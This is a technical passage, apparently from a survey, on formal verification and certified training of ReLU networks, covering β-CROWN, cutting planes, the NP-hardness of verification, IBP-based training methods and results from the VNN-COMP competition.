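Over the full box, the minimum is −1.5 at (1, 1). But z₁ equals 2 there, so the point does not belong to this case. Now choose any β ≥ 0 and add βz₁ to the right-hand side. Wherever z₁ ≤ 0, the added term is zero or negative, so the inequality remains true. Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂, the new bound is

margin ≥ 1.5 − (2 − β)x₁ − (1 − β)x₂

and its minimum over the box is 1.5 − |2 − β| − |1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound, −1.5. With β = 0.5 it is −0.5, and with β = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the case. It is also the exact minimum of the original linear function over the inputs with z₁ ≤ 0.

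When z₁ ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz₁ instead. In a deep network, it adds or subtracts such a term at every layer that contains a split neuron, then continues the substitution to the input. As with the slopes in α-CROWN, any permitted value of β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes and multipliers together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed ranges of the inner neurons, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program that includes the splits.

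The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose a second neuron has input w = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the verifier is considering the case z₁ ≤ 0 and w ≥ 0. No input satisfies both conditions. The verifier may add βz₁ − βw to the bound. This term equals β for every input, so the verifier can raise the bound without limit by increasing β, which proves that the case is empty. Without multipliers, CROWN can't recognise many of these cases. Wang and colleagues note that branch and bound with plain CROWN is therefore not complete unless a slower linear-programming solver checks the leftover cases. They proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete, because it finds the exact minimum once it has split every unstable ReLU.

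The verifier has to choose which neuron to split next. A common rule estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the one with the largest estimate. A more careful version computes the actual bounds for a few promising splits before choosing. The choice can affect how many cases the proof needs, but never whether the proof is valid.

With this approach, a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. On one set of CIFAR-10 problems, β-CROWN examined 208,018 branches per problem on average, compared with 1,021 for an older method based on linear programs, and took about a twentieth of the time. If time runs out, the smallest bound among the remaining cases is still a valid lower bound on the margin.

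### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every real behaviour of the network but rules out some of the impossible ones that the relaxation allows. In the two-neuron example, the following two inequalities exclude the outputs of 1.5 that the relaxation allows at the input (1, 0):

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂

The first inequality holds because x₁ ≤ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + x₂, and x₂ ≥ −1 gives 0 ≤ 1 + x₂. The second follows in the same way. Adding them gives ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 with no splits. The triangle does not imply these inequalities because it uses only the range of z₁, not the ranges of x₁ and x₂. Tjeng and colleagues mention that such additional constraints can improve their formulation.

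β-CROWN's multipliers only handle conditions on the sign of single neurons. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends bound propagation to any linear inequality, including ones that involve several neurons. It takes its cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver and uses them for fast bounds on a graphics processor. The paper acknowledges that a general-purpose solver may not produce the best cutting planes for neural networks, and that methods designed for this problem might find stronger ones faster.

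Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition using a combination of linear bounds, branch and bound, and cutting planes. For smaller networks, it also uses the mixed-integer formulation, with neuron ranges computed by α-CROWN.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also studied the problem of deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. For robustness, such an input is a counterexample. They argued that this problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Proving robustness means showing that no such input exists, so that problem is coNP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, but there is no known way to write a short proof for every robust network.

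The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Using inputs a, b and c with 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can test this clause:

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = ReLU(b − a − c)

It outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

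A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues tried to rule these out by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. This doesn't work, because at x = 0.5 both ReLUs are 0 and the condition holds. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) identified and repaired flaws in the proof, so the theorem still holds.

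A version of the construction fits the definition of local robustness exactly. Take a box with centre ½ and radius ½ in every input, so that each xᵢ ranges from 0 to 1, and let the margin be the sum of

- ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) for each clause, where each q is either an input or 1 minus an input
- ½ − ReLU(½ − xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ − ½) for each input

The term for each input is its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. No term is negative, so the margin is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The network is therefore robust if and only if the formula has no solution. A fast method that always determined robustness would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

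### Which restrictions make it easier

The network just described has only one hidden layer and one margin, so limiting the depth does not remove the hardness. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that the problem remains NP-hard for one-layer networks with simple inequalities, each of which restricts a single variable. They also proved that it remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number. These results apply to networks that calculate with real numbers, and the complexity for integer arithmetic on a chip is a separate question.

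Shrinking the box does not remove the hardness either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single linear output, for any set of permitted inputs that contains an open region. A smaller radius can still make a given network much easier to verify, because fewer neurons can change sign. This is compatible with the theorem because the hard network may be different for each box. For example, we could rescale the weights in the 3-SAT construction to fit a radius of 2/255.

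Accepting an approximate answer may not make verification easier. Froese and colleagues cite a result by Weng and colleagues that approximation is also hard for single-output networks when the number of layers is unlimited.

Limiting the number of ReLUs does make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange observed that, once we know which linear piece each ReLU is on, finding a counterexample is a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve. A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs also limits the number of combinations to try, so the whole problem takes polynomial time. The same argument works if only the number of unstable ReLUs is limited, because the stable ones are already linear. With k unstable ReLUs, we need to solve at most 2ᵏ linear programs, however large the rest of the network is.

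Any verification algorithm probably takes time exponential in k in the worst case, though possibly with a base smaller than 2. The 3-SAT network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, all unstable, so an algorithm that took subexponential time in k would also solve 3-SAT in subexponential time in the number of variables and clauses, which most experts believe is impossible.

All these theorems are about the worst case over an unlimited family of networks. A trained classifier is not a disguised 3-SAT formula, so its verification may be easy even if k is large. Conversely, a problem can be NP-hard in general and still be quick to solve for every network below a certain size. At 1,000 cases per second, working through every combination would take:

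| Unstable ReLUs | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

### Small in what?

Each bound takes less computation when a network has few parameters, but the worst-case number of cases depends on the number of unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs in five MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. The parameter counts below follow from the layer sizes, and the last column uses the average number of unstable ReLUs.

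| Network and training | Parameters | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | 2ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | about 2 million | 48,064 | 312 | 8 × 10⁹³ |
| Small convolutional, certified | 166,406 | 4,804 | 121 | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 166,406 | 4,804 | 546 | 2 × 10¹⁶⁴ |
| Two dense layers, adversarial | 199,210 | 400 | 55 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| One dense layer, certified | 397,510 | 500 | 298 | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |

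The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture as the LeNet-style network described earlier, but the one trained adversarially has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs as the one with certified training, and took nearly 40 times as long to verify. The large convolutional network has 96 times as many ReLUs as the network with one dense layer, but almost the same number of unstable ones.

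For the small certified network, where k averages 121, the mixed-integer solver needed only about two search nodes per image on average. None of these networks would be verifiable if the verifier had to try every combination, but a positive bound covers every combination below it in the search tree. If the verifier proves a case after 10 splits with k = 121, it can skip up to 2¹¹¹ combinations. A split can also make later neurons stable, because fixing one neuron's sign narrows the ranges of the neurons that depend on it. If a network is not robust, the search can end as soon as it finds a counterexample.

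The number of unstable ReLUs is therefore a guide to the worst-case verification time but doesn't fully determine the actual time. In the table, the network with one dense layer took longer to verify than the small adversarial one, despite having about half as many unstable ReLUs. One likely reason is that the verifier could rule out about three rival classes in advance, on average, for the adversarial network but none for the network with one dense layer.

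Depth matters because bounds are less precise in later layers, where a stable neuron may appear unstable. The neuron z₃ in the previous section was always inactive, but a verifier that used its interval range would treat it as unstable and might have to split it. k therefore depends partly on how precise the verifier's bounds are, and a shallow network has fewer layers in which imprecision can build up.

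A small number of inputs can also limit the number of cases. Each ReLU in the first layer changes sign along a flat boundary in the input space. As Froese and colleagues explain, m such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most 2ᵐ regions, and also at most on the order of mᵈ. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 50 ReLUs in the first layer, so their boundaries can create at most 2,369,936 regions, although 50 signs have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Each later layer can divide every region again, so six layers allow up to about 10³⁸ regions, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to list.

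Froese and colleagues found an algorithm that determines whether a single ReLU layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different outputs. Its running time grows in proportion to (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the size of the problem, where d is the number of inputs. With five inputs, the first factor is only 7,776. However, this algorithm does not solve the verification problem. For the special verification task they study, their guarantee is weaker. The running time is polynomial for any fixed d, but the degree of the polynomial can grow with d.

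When a network has few inputs, a verifier can also split the input box instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, each with narrower neuron ranges and probably fewer unstable ReLUs. Halving the range of all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. A controller that reads a few sensors can therefore be easier to verify than an image classifier with the same number of neurons. The MLPerf Tiny anomaly detector, with 640 inputs and 128 first-layer neurons, has too many inputs to benefit.

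## How certified training works: IBP, CROWN-IBP and their successors

In the previous section, a small MNIST network had less than a quarter as many unstable ReLUs after certified training as after adversarial training. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Certified training includes a verifier's bound in the loss, so each update adjusts the weights to improve that bound.

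### Two ways to approximate the worst case

Ideally, training would find the weights that minimise the average, over all training examples, of

max L(x), taken over all x in B(x₀, ε)

where L(x) is the loss at input x. This is a min-max problem, because training minimises what an attacker maximises. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which we can write in terms of the margins:

L = log(1 + exp(−m₁) + exp(−m₂) + …)

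with one term per rival class and the natural logarithm. It falls whenever a margin rises. Finding the maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, and training would have to do it for every image in every pass through the data, so all practical methods approximate it.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since the worst input in the box is at least as bad as any input the attack finds. A verifier gives an upper bound, because replacing each margin by its lower bound never decreases the loss.

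The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows the size of the gap. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose a weak attack stops at (0.5, 0).

| Source of the margin | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Weak attack | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| CROWN | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.70 |

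Adversarial training would minimize the loss of 0.20 and ignore the worse inputs that the attack missed. Certified training with IBP would minimize the bound of 1.70, which is far too pessimistic, but if training reduces it to 0.3, the true worst-case loss is also at most 0.3. A bound-based loss below log 2 (about 0.69) certifies that training image, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1, so every margin bound must be positive.

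### IBP and its two schedules

Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss:

κ × L(x₀) + (1 − κ) × L_IBP(ε)

During training, κ starts at 1, so that the network first learns to classify unperturbed images, and then falls to 0.5 or 0. Meanwhile, ε rises from 0 to the target radius or slightly beyond. For CIFAR-10, training lasted 100,000 steps. The first 5,000 were ordinary training, and over the next 50,000 ε rose to 10% above the target radius.

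The gradual increase in ε was essential. Without it, no network trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network that always predicts "1" achieves the same accuracy, because 1,135 of the 10,000 digits in MNIST's test set are ones.

With the schedule, IBP training is fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds for standard training, 3.5 seconds for IBP and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven attack steps. An older certified method based on linear relaxations took two minutes.

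Networks trained this way become easy for IBP to verify. For MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.79% of test images and a mixed-integer solver 91.95%. The gap was wider for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

### Why training has to start gently

Shi and colleagues calculated how fast intervals widen in an untrained network. If a layer has n inputs per neuron and random weights W that are symmetric around zero, the average interval width grows from one layer to the next by a factor of

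(n/2) × (average of |W|)

Each input interval adds its width times |W| to the output width, so the layer multiplies the width by a factor of n × average |W|, where n is the number of inputs. The ReLU then halves the width on average, because on average half of the range is negative and the ReLU sets that half to zero.

With Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing the starting weights, the factor is √n/4, where n is the number of inputs per neuron. A neuron with 128 inputs widens the intervals by a factor of 2.8, but the first dense layer of CNN-7, with 32,768 inputs per neuron, widens them by a factor of 45. By the same formula, intervals in CNN-7 would grow more than 100,000-fold between the first hidden layer and the sixth. Training at the full radius would therefore start from bounds too loose to be useful. When ε is close to 0, the intervals are narrow enough to be useful despite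 this growth, and training can limit their width as ε rises.

The optimiser can also tighten intervals by making ReLUs inactive. A ReLU that is inactive throughout the box outputs exactly 0, so its interval has no width. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training therefore favours inactive neurons. Too many of them reduce the network's capacity, and no gradient passes through them to make them active again.

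### CROWN-IBP: a tighter bound at the start

Zhang and colleagues addressed the loose early bounds by mixing in CROWN-IBP, the hybrid method that takes the inner ranges from IBP and makes one backward pass for the margins. Their loss has the same form as before, but the second term now uses the margin bound

(1 − β) × (IBP bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound)

In most of the CROWN-IBP experiments, β falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises, so training begins with the tighter bound and ends with plain IBP. The CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 2/255 keep β at 1 throughout, because linear bounds work well at small radii.

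The mixture is a valid lower bound for every β from 0 to 1, because a weighted average of two numbers that are at most the true margin is also at most the true margin. For the network with a second hidden layer in the earlier example, IBP gave −0.5 and CROWN-IBP gave −0.125. With β = 0.5 the bound is −0.31, which is below the true minimum of 1.

The backward pass takes more computation as the number of classes grows. Kaulen and colleagues describe a later refinement, loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each margin separately. This reduced the computation needed for training, but in experiments by Shi and colleagues, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion needed a long schedule to do well and sometimes did worse than plain IBP on a short one.

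### Shorter training through better starting weights

Shi and colleagues changed the weight initialization instead of using a tighter bound. They draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average of |W| is then 2/n, so the growth factor is 1 and the intervals keep the same average width from layer to layer.

They also add batch normalisation after every layer except the last. It shifts the centres of the intervals towards zero, which leaves a better balance of active and inactive neurons. Two further terms in the loss act only while ε is rising:

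- One penalises a layer if its intervals are much wider on average than the input intervals.
- The other penalises a layer if either active or inactive neurons contribute far more than the other group to the mean or the variance of the interval centres.

The weight on both terms falls to zero as ε reaches its target, so the final phase uses only the IBP loss.

With these changes, Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 in 160 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 to 3,200 in earlier research. They estimated that training takes 2.6 hours on a single graphics card, while the original IBP schedule would take about 45 hours of computing on the same type of card. When they added the changes one at a time, full batch normalisation produced the largest improvement. The new starting weights did not help on their own but did when combined with the two penalties.

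### SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP: attacks and bounds together

IBP training minimizes a very loose upper bound on the worst-case loss, which restricts the network so much that it lowers standard accuracy. More recent methods combine the bound with an attack to bring the training loss closer to the true worst case.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, runs IBP on a smaller box. An attack first finds a bad input, and IBP then bounds the margins over a small box around it. The sides of this box are τ times as long as those of the original, with τ between 0 and 1, and the box always stays inside the original. In the two-neuron example, a good attack moves towards (1, 0), the worst input. The small box has its centre at (1 − τ, 0), and IBP gives a margin of at least 0.5 − 2τ. With τ = 1 this is the full IBP bound of −1.5, and with τ = 0 it is the attack's margin of 0.5. SABR can also multiply the interval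 bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, which moves training closer to training on the attack alone.

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) introduced TAPS, which divides the network instead of shrinking the input box. IBP bounds the outputs of the first layers, and an attack searches the resulting box for values that make the remaining layers misclassify the input. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and the attack may underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel.

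MTL-IBP is simpler to write down:

α × L_IBP + (1 − α) × L_attack

In the example, with the weak attack at (0.5, 0), this loss is 0.20 for α = 0 and 1.70 for α = 1. It equals the true worst-case loss of 0.47 at α ≈ 0.18. In practice, finding this value of α would require exact verification, and the value differs between images and changes as the network trains, so developers choose α by experiment.

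De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes the general property behind such losses, which he calls expressivity. A loss is expressive if it equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the bound-based loss at α = 1, and rises continuously between them. Another example is CC-IBP, which mixes the margins before computing the loss:

(1 − α) × (margin under attack) + α × (IBP bound)

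For α = 0.1, the mixed margin is 1.2 and the CC-IBP loss is 0.26, compared with 0.35 for MTL-IBP. For the same α, the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is convex in the margins.

These losses take more compute per step than IBP because they require both an attack and a bound. They also need careful tuning. Kaulen and colleagues found that many published configurations were poorly tuned and that recent gains were smaller than earlier comparisons suggested, especially at larger radii.

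### Learning from a robust teacher: CC-DIST and AD-CERT

Adversarially trained networks usually have better standard accuracy than certified ones, but verifiers can prove little about them. Two methods from 2026 use such a network as the teacher in a form of knowledge distillation, where a second network, the student, learns both to imitate the teacher and to predict the correct labels.

CC-DIST, by De Palma, trains the student to keep its features, the values that enter the last layer, close to those the teacher computes for the unperturbed image, even when the student's input is perturbed. It does this by adding a penalty to the CC-IBP loss, based on the squared distance between the two networks' features. Like the CC-IBP loss, this penalty combines an attack with IBP.

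For example, a feature might have a teacher value of 1, a student value of 1.2 under attack, and an IBP range of 0 to 3 for the student. With α = 0.1, the method moves both ends of this range nine tenths of the way towards 1.2, giving 1.08 and 1.38. The penalty is the larger of the two ends' squared distances from the teacher's value, 0.38² ≈ 0.14. Using only the value under attack would give a penalty of 0.04, and using the full IBP range would give 4.

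AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, compares the output scores, which it first turns into class probabilities. Its loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on the original image, student on the attacked image) + α × L_IBP

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Its gradient with respect to the student's score for each class is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher assigns an image a 70% probability of being a cat and 25% of being a dog, training moves the student's probabilities under attack towards these values, whereas ordinary adversarial training would move them towards 100% cat.

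Melis and colleagues deliberately keep the teacher out of the interval bounds, whereas CC-DIST's penalty uses the bounds. In their own comparison, matching output scores gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching features.

The teacher is used only during training, so neither method adds anything to the program on a device. Developers of small networks often use distillation to transfer knowledge from a large network to a compact one. In both papers, however, the teacher has the same architecture as the student, so the experiments do not test whether a large robust teacher would help a small certified student.

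### Invalid losses, valid certificates

Most of these losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. Suppose SABR uses the weak attack at (0.5, 0) and τ = 0.1. IBP then proves that the margin is at least 1.1 within the small box, which gives a loss of 0.29. The worst input, (1, 0), lies outside that box, and its loss is 0.47.

| Training loss | Guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss? |
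|---|---|
| IBP or CROWN-IBP, κ = 0 | Yes |
| IBP or CROWN-IBP, κ above 0 | No, the loss on the original image may be much lower |
| SABR | No, the small box may not contain the worst input |
| TAPS | No, the attack on the later layers may miss the worst case |
| MTL-IBP, CC-IBP or CC-DIST, α below 1 | No, the attack may miss the worst input |
| AD-CERT, α below 1 | No, the attack may miss the worst input, and the teacher changes the target |

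AD-CERT's teacher term can exceed the worst-case loss, so it is not a lower bound on that loss. Suppose there are two classes and the student gives the true class a probability of 99% for every input in the box. Its worst-case loss is about 0.01, but if the teacher gives the true class 70%, the teacher term, a KL divergence, is 0.78.

None of this affects the validity of the final certificate. After training, a verifier checks the finished network using valid bounds over the full box. The proof depends only on the weights and the box, not on how the weights were chosen. A poor training loss can produce a network for which the verifier proves very little, but it can't lead to a false proof.

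With these losses, however, the developer depends more on a strong verifier. When α or τ is small, training does less to tighten the IBP bounds, and IBP alone may no longer prove much about the finished network. De Palma points out that the better trade-offs of recent methods rely on branch and bound after training. On the MTL-IBP network described in the first section, for example, a complete verifier certified many more test images than CROWN did.

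### Why loose intervals train better

A tighter bound should be better for training because it is closer to the true worst case. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues proved in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) that this would be true with a perfect optimiser. If relaxation A is always at least as tight as relaxation B, then for any given weights, A certifies every image that B does. This includes the weights with which B certifies the most images, so A's best possible result is at least as good as B's.

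In practice they found almost the reverse. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with different relaxations at a radius of 0.3. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they plotted the share of images it certified on a normally trained network as the radius increased, and took the area under the curve.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
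| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (β = 1 throughout) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is the clearest case. It treats stable neurons as exact linear functions and gives each unstable one a constant range, so it is provably tighter than IBP. Training with it still gave a worse result. The optimiser must have found worse weights.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. An example is the neuron z₃ = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 2.5 from the section on bounds. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so CROWN's area rule selects lower lines with slope 1, and the lower end of z₃ is −4.5. If training reduces the biases of z₁ and z₂ by just 0.01, the negative side of each range becomes longer than the positive side. The rule then switches to slope 0, and the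 lower end jumps to −2.5. IBP gives −2.5 in both cases.

Training follows the gradient, which only describes how the loss changes very close to the current weights. Just below the jump, the lower end of z₃ is constant, so the gradient doesn't reflect that a slightly larger bias would reduce this lower end by 2. hBox has a similar problem because its treatment of a neuron changes abruptly when the neuron becomes stable.

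Fast-Lin has no such jumps. Its lower line has slope u/(u − l), which changes smoothly with the range [l, u], yet it gave the worst result in the table. The second property, sensitivity, has to explain this result. A sensitive loss curves strongly as the weights change, so the gradient predicts the loss well only over small steps. The formulas suggest where this sensitivity comes from. If we hold all layers but one fixed, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in that layer's weights. Linear relaxations contain fractions such as u/(u − l), in which the weights affect both the numerator and the denominator, and backward substitution multiplies these fractions across layers.

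The evidence for these two causes is suggestive but not conclusive. Jovanović and colleagues found the pattern across several data sets and architectures. They also tried to modify relaxations to improve one property at a time, but this often made another worse, so the effect of each is difficult to measure separately.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier proposed a different explanation, that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much. They trained a small four-layer MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 and tracked the size of its second-layer weights. With a linear relaxation, the weights did not grow, and they began to shrink at an ε of about 0.2, while the share of images without a proof rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. This is a single example, and they present their explanation as a conjecture. It is compatible with the other explanation, since a difficult loss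 may drive the optimiser towards small weights.

One remedy for an overly jagged loss is to smooth it. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) identifies the main challenge as combining tight bounds with a loss that is continuous, smooth and insensitive to small changes. Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over many nearby weights, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the current ones. In the z₃ example, the average lower end would move gradually from −2.5 to −4.5 as the biases increase, and the gradient would reflect the decline in advance. Estimating the average requires extra loss evaluations at each step, on top of a relaxation that already takes more computation than IBP. In August 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still described IBP-based methods as giving the best results.

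### What interval-certifiable networks can compute

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that accurate networks that IBP can verify exist, though the paradox concerns which networks training finds. For any continuous function f on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP output range on every box in the region is within δ of the true range of f. For example, if an ideal classifier has a margin of at least 0.1 throughout each box we care about, then with δ = 0.05 some network has an IBP lower bound on the margin of at least 0.05 on all of them, so IBP can certify every one.

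*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem from ReLU to a broad class of activation functions that the paper calls "squashable".

A small example shows how extra neurons can make intervals tighter. The function |x| needs only two ReLUs:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x between −1 and 1, IBP gives an upper limit of 2, although the true maximum is 1. Now cut the height of the function into N slices and compute each slice as

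cₖ = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(Nx − k) − ReLU(−Nx − k)), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

The average of the slices is again exactly |x| for every x from −1 to 1. But the outer ReLU prevents any slice from exceeding 1, even if IBP counts both inner ReLUs at once. The error of the IBP range is therefore at most 1/(2N) for any interval of inputs. Ten slices take 30 neurons and limit the error to 0.05. Halving that limit takes twice as many neurons. All these networks compute the same function, so the extra neurons only tighten the IBP range.

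Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a negative result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that IBP cannot prove. The two-neuron network illustrates how this can happen. It is robust at every radius below 1.25, but IBP can prove this only for radii below 0.625.

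This is consistent with the approximation theorem because the choices come in a different order. Baader and colleagues start with a function and a tolerance, then choose a suitable network. In the limit theorem, the network is fixed first, and the property that IBP can't prove about it is chosen afterwards. A developer who only needs a proof at 2/255 may never encounter that property.

The same paper has a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, at least 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an IBP proof of robustness for every point. The boxes around the points do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists. IBP can therefore require more layers, even for a problem that one hidden layer could otherwise solve.

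These theorems don't establish how accurate an interval-certifiable network can be if it must fit in 96 KB, the size of the MLPerf Tiny image classifier. The approximation theorem allows as many neurons as the construction needs, and it doesn't show that gradient-based training would find the right weights. The limit theorems show that some properties or sets of points are difficult for IBP, but not that photographs or spoken keywords are. They also apply only to IBP, so an exact verifier may still prove what IBP can't. Only experiments can determine how much accuracy a small network loses under certified training.

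## Experiments on verification time

Depending on how a network was trained, an exact verifier may find a proof in about a second or time out, even when the networks have identical layers. Size also affects verification time, but mainly for very small networks and networks with few inputs.

### Two early results

Tjeng and colleagues, who verify networks with mixed-integer programming, were the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at a radius of 0.1. Their solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test digits and proved robustness for all the others, so certified accuracy and true robust accuracy were both 95.62%. The classifier was the small convolutional network with certified training described earlier, which would fit on the MLPerf Tiny microcontroller board.

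Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, then trained networks specifically to make them quick to verify. They first made the weights sparse, meaning that many of them are zero. This alone made some previously intractable problems solvable. They then added a penalty to the training loss for each ReLU with input range [l, u]:

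−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product l·u is negative only if the range includes both negative and positive values. A neuron with the range [−2, 2] has a penalty of 0.995, while one with the range [0.5, 4.5] has a penalty of −0.997. Both ranges are equally wide, so training can lower the penalty by moving a range away from zero without narrowing it. Adding the penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Developers can add it to many training methods, including adversarial training, because it doesn't require a bound on the margin.

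### The verification competition

The most extensive recent measurements come from the annual competition VNN-COMP. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits normally total at most six hours. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Most teams chose a machine with a 24 GB graphics card.

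A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which gives every benchmark equal weight. Speed earns no extra points. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, with 3,373 instances in total. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the four leading tools:

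| Tool | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (93.8%) |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92.1%) |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79.4%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78.2%) |

All four verifiers can use a graphics card and split problems into cases. Vibecheck combines several known techniques, and its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT encloses the possible neuron values in zonotopes, shapes that, unlike boxes, capture some of the dependence between neurons. NeuralSAT uses a method from solvers for logical formulas, which record each contradiction they find to avoid repeating it.

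SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, is a useful baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and leaves the instance unsolved if all three fail. It never splits a neuron, so an instance it can prove probably doesn't need an exact verifier. It solved 1,551 instances (46%), but only 544 of these were proofs, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

### The same layers, trained in three ways

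The CORA benchmark comes close to a controlled experiment on training. All its networks have seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs each, 1,750 in total. The layer sizes imply 575,260 parameters for MNIST and 1,147,260 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. At one byte per parameter, these networks are larger than the MLPerf Tiny models but would fit in 2 MB of flash memory.

For each of the three data sets, the benchmark includes one network trained normally, one trained with IBP and one trained with set-based training, which passes zonotopes through the network instead of boxes. The benchmark has 180 instances across these nine networks, with an average time limit of 30 seconds.

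Across all tools, the competition produced 127 counterexamples and 26 proofs, and 27 instances remained unsolved. Ladner and colleagues list the instances by number, and the results for the first 60 repeat in groups of three:

| Position in each group of three | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Third | 20 | 0 | 0 |

This pattern is too regular to be a coincidence, and it suggests that the list cycles through three networks for the same data set, one for each training method. If so, the tools proved one network robust on all 20 images but did not determine whether another was robust on 19 of them, although both networks have the same layers and the same number of ReLUs.

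The list doesn't give the training method for each row. The network with 18 counterexamples probably came from normal training, but either of the other methods could have produced the one that the tools verified completely.

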